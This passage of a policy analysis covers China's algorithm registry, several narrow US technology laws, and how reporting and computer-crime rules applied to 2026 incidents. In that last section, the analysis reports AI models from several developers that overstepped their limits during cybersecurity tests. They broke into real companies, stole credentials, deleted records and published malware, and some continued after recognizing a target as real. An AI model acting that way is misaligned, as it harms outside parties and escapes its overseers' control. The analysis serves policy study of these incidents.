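China was already regulating algorithms one use at a time while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. On December 31, 2021, four Chinese agencies issued the country's first major binding regulation of algorithms, which covers the software that chooses what people see online. The regulation created a registry where companies must describe their algorithms to the state, and regulators have since required filings for deepfake tools, chatbots and AI companions. Because this early, narrow rule was about algorithms, it shows more directly than copyright or data breach law how a first AI law affects later ones.

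### News feeds, delivery riders and prices

The Communist Party's original concern was that algorithmic news feeds threatened its ability to set the agenda of public debate. ByteDance's news app Toutiao used an algorithm to select each reader's feed, with little role for editors. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the term "algorithmic recommendation" in state media to a party backlash against ByteDance's apps in 2017. To protect the party's control of the news, the regulation requires platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to manually intervene in lists of trending topics.

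Officials added other concerns as they drafted the text. Journalists and academics had documented how scheduling algorithms made food delivery work exploitative and dangerous, and there was a public outcry. The government was also cracking down on large technology companies in 2021. The final text, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest and bars them from setting unreasonably different prices based on customers' habits. Users can switch off personalized recommendations, and a company must explain itself when an algorithm has a major influence on users' interests. Officials dropped the earlier draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

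The regulation was thus narrow in a different way from COPPA or California's breach law. It covered one kind of technology but several harms.

### What a company files

A start-up that launches a video app with a personalized feed has 10 working days to file its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, or one of its provincial offices then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the app must display. On paper, the regulator can refuse only if the documents are incomplete. The start-up must update the filing within 10 working days of any change.

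Services must register only if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning they could sway public debate or get people to act together. This test comes from a 2018 regulation for controlling speech, which required security assessments of forums, chat groups, live streaming and similar services.

The public learns little from the registry. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, looked at the first 30 filings, which the CAC published in August 2022. Most were a single page. The social network Weibo gave an explanation that an outsider could more or less have guessed. It said that it compiles its list of popular searches by adding up measures of searching, discussion and sharing, and multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

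Screenshots that Sheehan and Du found in the registry's user manual show that companies must also give regulators the name and source of every dataset used to train the algorithm, and say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Companies must upload the security self-assessment as well, though its required contents were not public. The filing does not appear to give the state access to the code. Officials may not have understood everything they received. According to one report that Sheehan and Du cite, ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

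Authorities can also assess an algorithm's security themselves and set a deadline for fixing any problems. If a company fails to file, they can warn it and order it to comply. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000. The fine is trivial for a company like ByteDance, so the more serious penalty is the suspension, which would freeze its news feed.

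### Deepfakes, then chatbots

Face-swap videos led to the second regulation, which covers "deep synthesis", a term the technology company Tencent had promoted as a milder alternative to "deepfakes". The text, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), requires conspicuous labels on synthetic content that might mislead the public. Providers must also verify users' identities and, if their tools edit faces or voices, carry out a security assessment.

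The drafters reused the filing system from the 2021 recommendation rules. The version in the legal database CYRILLA has providers register "in accordance with" those rules. Companies that supply the underlying technology must also register, so a face-swap app that licenses another company's model could lead to two filings. App stores must check a service's filing and assessment, which lets the CAC enforce the registry without finding every app itself.

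The agencies finalized the deep synthesis rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those rules already covered most generated text, but the CAC published draft rules on generative AI the following April. Sheehan writes that the draft overlapped almost entirely with the earlier rules, with more emphasis on text and training data. The final version took effect on August 15, 2023.

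The table compares the draft measures with the final text. The draft is from Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The descriptions of the final text are from Sun and Zeng's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*.

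| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | Every generative AI service for the public | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilize people |
| Training data | The provider must ensure that it is accurate and objective | The provider must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Prohibited output | The provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | The provider must stop it, remove it and report it; no three-month deadline |
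| Users' real names | Required | No such clause |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

Sun and Zeng attribute many of the changes to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. Six other agencies, including some whose job is to promote the industry, joined the CAC in issuing the final text.

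Officials weakened several new duties that hardly any chatbot could have met. For example, no developer can ensure the accuracy of training data drawn from much of the internet. The final text kept the inherited filing duty and restored its 2021 threshold after the draft had gone beyond it. Some of the relief was also limited, because chatbot providers still have to verify identities under the deep synthesis rules, and authorities can still fine them under China's general laws on cybersecurity and data.

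In practice, the filing became more demanding for chatbots than the 2021 text suggests. By September 4, 2023, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to offer their services. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views of the process. Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration much like licensing, while the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their assessments with a local CAC office. Both may be right, because local offices have offered a simpler procedure to companies that build on an already approved model. Officials turned the filing into a permit at least for the developers of the underlying models, a change that Mahoney and Thelen would call conversion.

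### Labels and AI companions

The labeling rules issued in March 2025, which took effect that September, extend the deep synthesis rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites both earlier regulations as part of its legal basis. Besides visible labels, AI services must now put hidden ones in a file's metadata, and platforms must check for them. When a company files its algorithm, it must also provide information about its labels.

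In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which took effect on July 15. The December 2025 draft covered any AI product that interacts with people emotionally by imitating a human personality. The final text requires the emotional interaction to be ongoing, and exempts customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. To offer other companions to children under 14, they need a guardian's consent. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It must also remind users how long they have spent after every two hours of continuous use, compared with every three hours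 in the American rules.

According to a Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companion providers must still file their algorithms under the 2021 regulation, and officials will check the filings every year. Companies must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must again check both the filing and the assessment.

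The usual fine is still 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, with up to 200,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health. In November 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, capped the fines that ministries can set in their own rules at almost exactly those amounts, which explains the repeated figures more simply than copying does.

Companies began responding to the rules before they took effect. Ten days before the deadline, Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba had moved to disable customized humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. The companies may have found it cheaper to remove the feature than to make it comply.

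Sheehan expected in 2023 that the separate regulations would prepare the way for a general AI law. The State Council planned to submit a draft in 2023 and again in 2024, but omitted it from its plan for 2025, and China does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), describes a system of separate rules for different uses of AI, under general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

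### Why the registry lasted

In less than five years, Chinese regulators extended their rules from news feeds to deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions, using the same registry each time. Sheehan calls such reusable tools "regulatory scaffolding". Once the CAC had built the website and trained staff to read filings, adding another kind of algorithm took little extra work. Companies had also learned the procedure and had staff to handle it. Pierson associates such set-up costs and learning effects with path dependence.

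The evidence for lock-in is much weaker, since nothing in the legal texts suggests that regulators passed over a better procedure. The registry also did not stop them from trying other methods, such as labels, limits on children's use and a duty to contact a suicidal user's family. In 2023 they relaxed several demands within three months of proposing them. A regulator that wants to know which algorithms influence the public has an obvious reason to keep a list of them, regardless of which rules came first.

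The filing threshold, a test of influence over public opinion, is a better candidate for lock-in than the registry. It dates from 2018, before chatbots were an important product, and it still determined who had to file under the generative AI measures. The CAC dropped it from its April 2023 draft, but it returned after companies complained about the draft's burdens. Their wish for lighter rules therefore explains its survival at least as well as habit does.

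### What the filings can show about severe risks

The registry can miss a dangerous model before its public release. For example, if a laboratory in Shanghai trained a model that was unusually good at designing viruses, and only its own researchers used it for six months, the laboratory would not have to file anything. The generative AI measures exempt organizations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. If somebody stole the model or it escaped the laboratory's control during that time, regulators might never have heard of it.

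If the laboratory then releases the model as a public chatbot, officials might learn from the list of datasets in the filing that the developer had trained it on virology data, and they would at least know from the registry whom to contact. But a list of datasets is poor evidence of what a model can do. Somebody would have to test the model for dangerous skills, and the standard for assessing generative AI, published in February 2024, concentrates on other things. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement, and calls for companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions.

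Regulators could change the tests without replacing the registry. The rules on AI companions already specify what an assessment must cover, including how well a company recognizes users in crisis. A similar list for the most capable models could include whether they help with biological weapons or try to evade human control. Covering models used internally would be harder because the current trigger is a service's influence on the public. Regulators would need a trigger based on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it.

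Chinese authorities have begun to address severe risks through other measures, most of them nonbinding. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not specify what developers must do.

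The ethics rules that ten ministries issued in spring 2026 are more concrete. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as turning abstract principles into procedures that others can check. Organizations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and experts must also review some high-risk work. The rules could apply to research long before a public service exists, which the registry doesn't cover. But the high-risk work that Latham & Watkins mention affects people's behavior, emotions or health, and no binding Chinese rule appears to require a developer to test a model for catastrophic abilities before using it internally.

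## Narrow laws that did not become templates

Most of the laws described so far served as models for later ones, so a feature they share could be mistaken for the reason they spread. California's breach notification law, for example, was the first of its kind, and every other state eventually followed it. But each of the five laws below was also a first, and other American legislatures mostly did not adopt its procedure. These five cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how often narrow laws spread, but they can count against an explanation if a law had the supposed advantage and few legislatures copied it.

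### A special right for chip layouts

In the early 1980s, a rival could open an American computer chip, photograph its layers and manufacture a copy for a small fraction of what the design had cost. Copyright did not clearly protect the layout, because the layout was part of a useful object, and few layouts were inventive enough for a patent. Intel and other manufacturers asked Congress for help, and the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 created a separate right for chip layouts. A company that registers a layout within two years of first selling the chip can stop others from copying it for ten years. Competitors may still take the chip apart to study it and use what they learn in their own original layouts.

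The right soon mattered little. Chips gained more layers, and making them came to depend on process details that photographs don't show, so straightforward copying stopped being a good business. Very few infringement cases reached an appeals court. The change in manufacturing would have discouraged copying even without the act, though the small number of cases could also mean that the act was an effective deterrent.

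The act spread quickly abroad. It generally protected foreign chips only if their home country protected American ones, so Japan passed a similar law in 1985 and the European Community adopted a directive in 1986. A 1994 trade agreement then made layout protection compulsory for members of the World Trade Organization. Dozens of countries adopted a right that hardly anyone was using, so the number of adoptions is not a good measure of a law's usefulness. In the United States, some scholars proposed a similar right designed for software, but Congress left software under copyright.

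### Video rentals and tracking pixels

In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of 146 films rented by the household of Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. A shop that knowingly and without the customer's consent reveals which videos a customer rented can owe at least $2,500 in damages. An early version of the bill also protected library records, but Congress dropped that part because it could not agree on when the police should have access to them. The same rule would have worked well for books, and Michigan passed a law that covered them, but Congress never did.

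Schwartz prefers sectoral privacy laws to a general federal one partly because a general statute might ossify. The video act shows that a narrow statute can ossify too. Congress has substantially changed it once, in a law signed in January 2013 that let customers consent online, for up to two years, to the sharing of their viewing history. Netflix had lobbied for the change so that its customers could share on Facebook what they watched.

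Plaintiffs' lawyers did far more than Congress to update the act. It covers businesses that deal in video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials", and in 2012 a federal judge held that this could include Hulu's streaming service. From about 2022, lawyers filed hundreds of suits against news, sports and entertainment sites that used the Meta Pixel, a tracking code. When a visitor watches a video, the code may send Facebook the video's title and the visitor's account number. A site with 100,000 such viewers could in theory owe $250 million.

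Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, and private plaintiffs brought it about without help from an agency. Appeals courts have disagreed about how broadly the act applies. In 2024 one held that a person who signs up for a basketball league's free newsletter can count as a customer, and in 2025 another rejected that reading in a case against Paramount. The first court then held, in a different suit, that the act covers only information an ordinary person could use to identify a viewer. That ruling greatly weakened the pixel suits in New York, where many media companies are based, because few people can read a string of tracking code.

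### Fingerprints in Illinois

Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt in 2007, and its customers in Illinois had reason to fear that it would sell their prints. A person can replace a stolen credit card but not a fingerprint. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 therefore requires a private company, before it collects a fingerprint, face scan or similar data, to explain in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep them, and to get a written release. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, plus legal fees.

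Hardly anyone used the act until 2015, when Facebook users sued over software that suggested names for the faces in their photos. Two rulings by the Illinois Supreme Court then made such cases much riskier for companies. In 2019 the court let a mother sue the Six Flags amusement park for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without the required paperwork, though she claimed no other harm. In 2023, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, it held that each scan was a separate violation.

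For example, if an employer fails to get one signed form from an employee who clocks in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year, it commits 500 violations a year, which come to $500,000 at the lower rate. White Castle estimated that it could owe up to $17 billion. The court said judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the statute.

The legislature did so in August 2024. Under the amendment, a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects their print in the same way, so the employee's claim falls from $500,000 to $1,000. An electronic signature now counts as a written release. Legislators kept the private right of action and the rule that a plaintiff does not need to show further harm.

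By then, Facebook had settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million over its photo service, and TikTok for $92 million in a case that also involved other privacy laws. In 2022, a jury awarded truck drivers $228 million against the railroad BNSF, but the judge ordered a new trial on damages, and the parties then settled for $75 million.

Other states also regulated biometric data, but few let individuals sue, as Illinois does. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington in 2017, and both left enforcement to the attorney general. By the end of 2023, according to ITIF's *How Congress Can Foster a Digital Single Market in America*, only a handful of states had biometric privacy laws, while twelve had general privacy laws. ITIF, a think tank that wants Congress to override such state laws, argues that the Illinois lawsuits deterred some companies from offering services there. Sony,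 for example, did refuse to sell its robot dog in Illinois because the dog recognizes faces.

State enforcement, like private lawsuits, could make a biometric law expensive for companies. Texas brought its first major case under its law in 2022, and Meta later agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. But the Texas law depends on an attorney general who wants to enforce it, and it went almost unenforced for thirteen years.

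### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer using such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the software is being used. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the software selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

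The city's rules also let employers decide whether the law covers them. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

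These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided its software fell outside the definition, or might have sent the notice only to people who applied. The study calls this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the companies that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law. The sample also leaned toward employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about warehouses and restaurants.

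Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Withholding a bad report would be rational, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law, while the city was unlikely to notice its absence and the penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

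Even an honest audit can miss discrimination, because the city lets a software vendor pool data from many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the official guidance also appears to merge data from different jobs. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women for one job, and the reverse for another, with equal numbers of applicants. The ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.6 for each job, but 1.0 once the auditor combines them.

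In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". When the auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

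Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer who was supposedly breaking the law. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to go beyond a mainly complaint-driven approach. It accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so enforcement that depends on their complaints will rarely begin.

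The agency may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a larger budget and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Legislators in New Jersey and New York State have proposed requiring bias audits, but no state appears to have enacted a requirement modeled on the city's. Illinois instead amended its civil rights act in 2024 to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, leaving enforcement to the state agency and courts that already handle discrimination cases.

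### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 went well beyond hiring, covering "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and education. Its main rule required companies that develop or use such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

A Denver hospital that used software to rank applicants for nursing jobs would have had to set up a risk management program and complete an impact assessment. The assessment would have described the software's purpose and data, the risk of discrimination and what the hospital was doing about it. The hospital would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the software. If it followed these steps, a court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care. If it discovered discrimination, it would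 have had to tell the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. In 2025 they could agree only to postpone it until June 30, 2026. Musk's xAI then challenged the act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general had promised not to enforce the act that summer.

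Governor Polis had meanwhile convened a task force, which met for about six months, according to the Colorado House Democrats. Legislators introduced its replacement bill on May 1. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, the 2024 act's Senate sponsor, also sponsored the replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to wider concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the delay of the EU's AI Act.

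The new law drops the impact assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, the duty to prevent discrimination. From January 1, 2027, the hospital must tell applicants that it uses the software. If the software materially influences a rejection, the hospital must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong facts about herself and ask for a review by a trained person with authority to reverse the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

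These rights help most when the software had the wrong facts, for example if it overlooked a nursing license, and less when it had the right facts but ranked women lower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores", and it requires the hospital to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A reviewer who sees one file at a time may also miss a pattern that an impact assessment might have revealed. The applicant can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but she would first have to suspect discrimination.

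Colorado's replacement law looks much like American credit law. Since 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act has required lenders and employers to tell people when they turn them down because of a credit report, and has let those people dispute errors in the report. Colorado's new text cites that act and accepts the federal notices for credit decisions if they contain the required information. Legislators may have done this only to spare banks from sending a second notice. Even so, Colorado replaced a new kind of duty with rules close to a procedure that companies had followed for half a century.

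The dispute is now over the attorney general's detailed rules. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least a year to comply in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and objects that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

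No other state appears to have put the 2024 version into force. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. In Connecticut, where the model largely originated, the Senate passed a bill in 2024, but the governor threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. Texas began with a bill much like Colorado's, but the law it enacted in June 2025 prohibits only intentional discrimination. California's new rules on automated decisions require risk assessments, but the California privacy agency wrote them under the state's 2018 privacy act. The rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the thresholds for coverage are very different.

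### Testing the usual explanations

Each common explanation for a law's failure to spread fits only some of the five laws. These explanations are industry opposition, expensive private lawsuits, poor early enforcement and technical obsolescence.

| Law | Industry opposition | Private lawsuits | Poor early enforcement | Obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layouts, 1984 | No, chip makers asked for it | Rare | Hardly tested | Yes |
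| Video privacy, 1988 | Limited | Costly, but only decades later | Little activity for two decades | Only for rental shops |
| Illinois biometrics, 2008 | Strong once the lawsuits began | Very costly | Little activity until 2015 | No |
| New York City hiring, 2021 | Some, mainly over scope | None under the law itself | Yes | No |
| Colorado AI, 2024 | Strong | None under the act | Never enforced | No |

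The dates weaken the argument about private lawsuits. Texas left enforcement to its attorney general in 2009, six years before the first large case in Illinois, so its legislators could not have been reacting to the settlements. The settlements better explain the choices of states that acted later. Similarly, evidence of New York City's weak enforcement appeared only in 2024 and 2025, after legislators elsewhere had let the first imitations stall.

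Some laws that spread had the same supposed handicaps. California's breach notification law also met business opposition and let customers sue, though only if a violation had injured them. Illinois's biometric privacy law let people sue over a missing consent form, and courts could multiply the damages by the number of people and, for a time, by the number of scans.

The cost to companies explains the difference between the two laws better than publicity does. The ChoicePoint scandal helped breach notification to spread, but Facebook's settlement should have promoted the Illinois act at least as well, since it paid people in Illinois who filed a claim roughly $400 each and users elsewhere nothing. A company that already knows how to write breach letters can send them in another state at little extra cost. A copy of the Illinois act would have exposed it to another huge group of plaintiffs,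 so it had good reason to fight each new bill. Pierson's coordination effects would help breach notification laws to spread but do little for laws like the Illinois act.

Colorado's 2024 act fits this explanation less well, because one impact assessment could have served a company in several states. But because the act was repeatedly delayed, few companies had finished building a compliance system that they would want other states to accept. New York City's law gave auditors, including the firm where Timko and Schmidt work, an interest in its survival because they sell the tests it requires. But the auditing business was small, and employers who could place themselves outside the law had no reason to want it adopted elsewhere.

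## A test in 2026, when AI agents broke into real systems

On July 21, 2026, less than seven months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By September 18, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The break-ins were the first serious test of the new rules on reporting AI incidents, and lawyers still disagree about whether the European rules applied.

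### What the companies disclosed

The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. It describes four cases in which a Claude model was supposed to attack an invented target inside a closed test. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open.

One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. A third, an internal research model, broke into another company's systems but stopped once it identified them as real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

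Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company, which it did not name. It blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the outside testing company that had also run Anthropic's tests. NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would provide a full retrospective.

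Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such incidents, notes that Google knew about the breaches in July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google said they did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

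| Cases | Break-in | Discovery | Notice to victims | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | July 24 | July 27, but one victim was hard to reach | First notice unknown; gave the EU documents by October | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By September | Unknown | September |
| Meta, one | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 |
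| Google, three | May | By July | Unknown | Unknown | September 18 |

Companies may have told the authorities even where the column on authorities has gaps. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records law, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has filed one.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching two days after OpenAI's announcement and found the three cases the next day. The two victims it could reach at first had noticed nothing. The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organization. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million more transcripts and found nothing as serious.

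### Did SB 53 or the AI Act require a report?

The break-ins do not seem to meet any of SB 53's grounds for a report. Nobody appears to have been hurt, no company has disclosed damage on a catastrophic scale, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions. Pho reports that the state reached the same conclusion about the break-in at Hugging Face. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, adds that the law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect.

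California's legislators had foreseen this sort of event. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) shows that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but only if the attack could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. A California State Assembly committee had described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", which would fit a model breaking into strangers' computers much better than the definition does.

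SB 53 gave the state one other way to learn about the break-ins. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary could describe a break-in, but only if the company had discovered it and judged it relevant to catastrophic risk.

The European rules fit better because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches, and Anthropic's case involving deleted records could reasonably qualify. If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline ran from July 24, it expired on July 29, a day before the public announcement. Google's cases look weaker because *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information. Meta, which did not sign the code, is subject only to the AI Act's general reporting duty.

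### The dispute over research and testing

The AI Act may not apply to these tests at all, in which case the points above are moot. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. All four Anthropic cases happened in tests that the company regularly runs before release.

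Lawyers therefore argue that the exemption puts the break-ins beyond the act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission's best argument is probably that developers must properly assess a model's risks before selling it, and that a break-in during testing is evidence that the developer did not. This argument would work for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which became commercial products, but less well for the internal research model, which could be just as dangerous.

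The Commission could also argue that a test connected to the internet is no longer confined to a laboratory, and so counts as testing "in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover. But the act uses that phrase for planned trials that gather data outside the laboratory, so it poorly fits an accidental connection. A separate exception for scientific research is unlikely to help the companies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes it from the exception for product-oriented research, which better describes testing a model that a company plans to sell.

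The exemption makes sense because developers need to find out what a model can do before they can describe its risks. Regulators want companies to look for dangerous skills, as these tests did. The exemption also suits most of the products that European safety law was written for, since a toaster that fails in the factory's laboratory can't damage another company's property. But an AI model can cause that kind of damage during testing, months before anyone sells it.

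### Breach notices and computer crime

Breach notification law may have required the victims to send notices about what an AI model had done to them. In Anthropic's case with the shared name, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic has not said what the rows contained, so it is unclear whether California's law or the GDPR would have required a notice.

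Either way, a victim that hadn't noticed the break-in could hardly have missed a deadline before Anthropic contacted it, about three months after the earliest break-in. If Gemini took nothing, Google's three victims probably didn't have to notify anyone under California's rule.

Computer-crime law is harder to apply to these facts because it depends on intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Some of its offenses require only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also concerns intentional access.

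A human tester who behaved like Opus 4.7 could face prosecution. The model recognized that its target was a real company, assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise, and continued. But a prosecutor can't charge a model, and Anthropic's staff, who had intended an attack on a fictional target, did not know the test was connected to the internet.

American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work if they act at least partly for the company's benefit. To use that rule here, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a model can be treated as an employee and has intentions of its own. No court appears to have accepted this.

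Proving a model's intentions would also be hard. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied solely on the model's stated beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a person did this, jurors might call it willful blindness, but it is unclear whether the concept means anything for software.

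SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this difficulty. It includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if committed by a human", so nobody has to establish what the model intended. Legislators could use the same wording in a reporting rule or in a law that makes developers pay for the damage.

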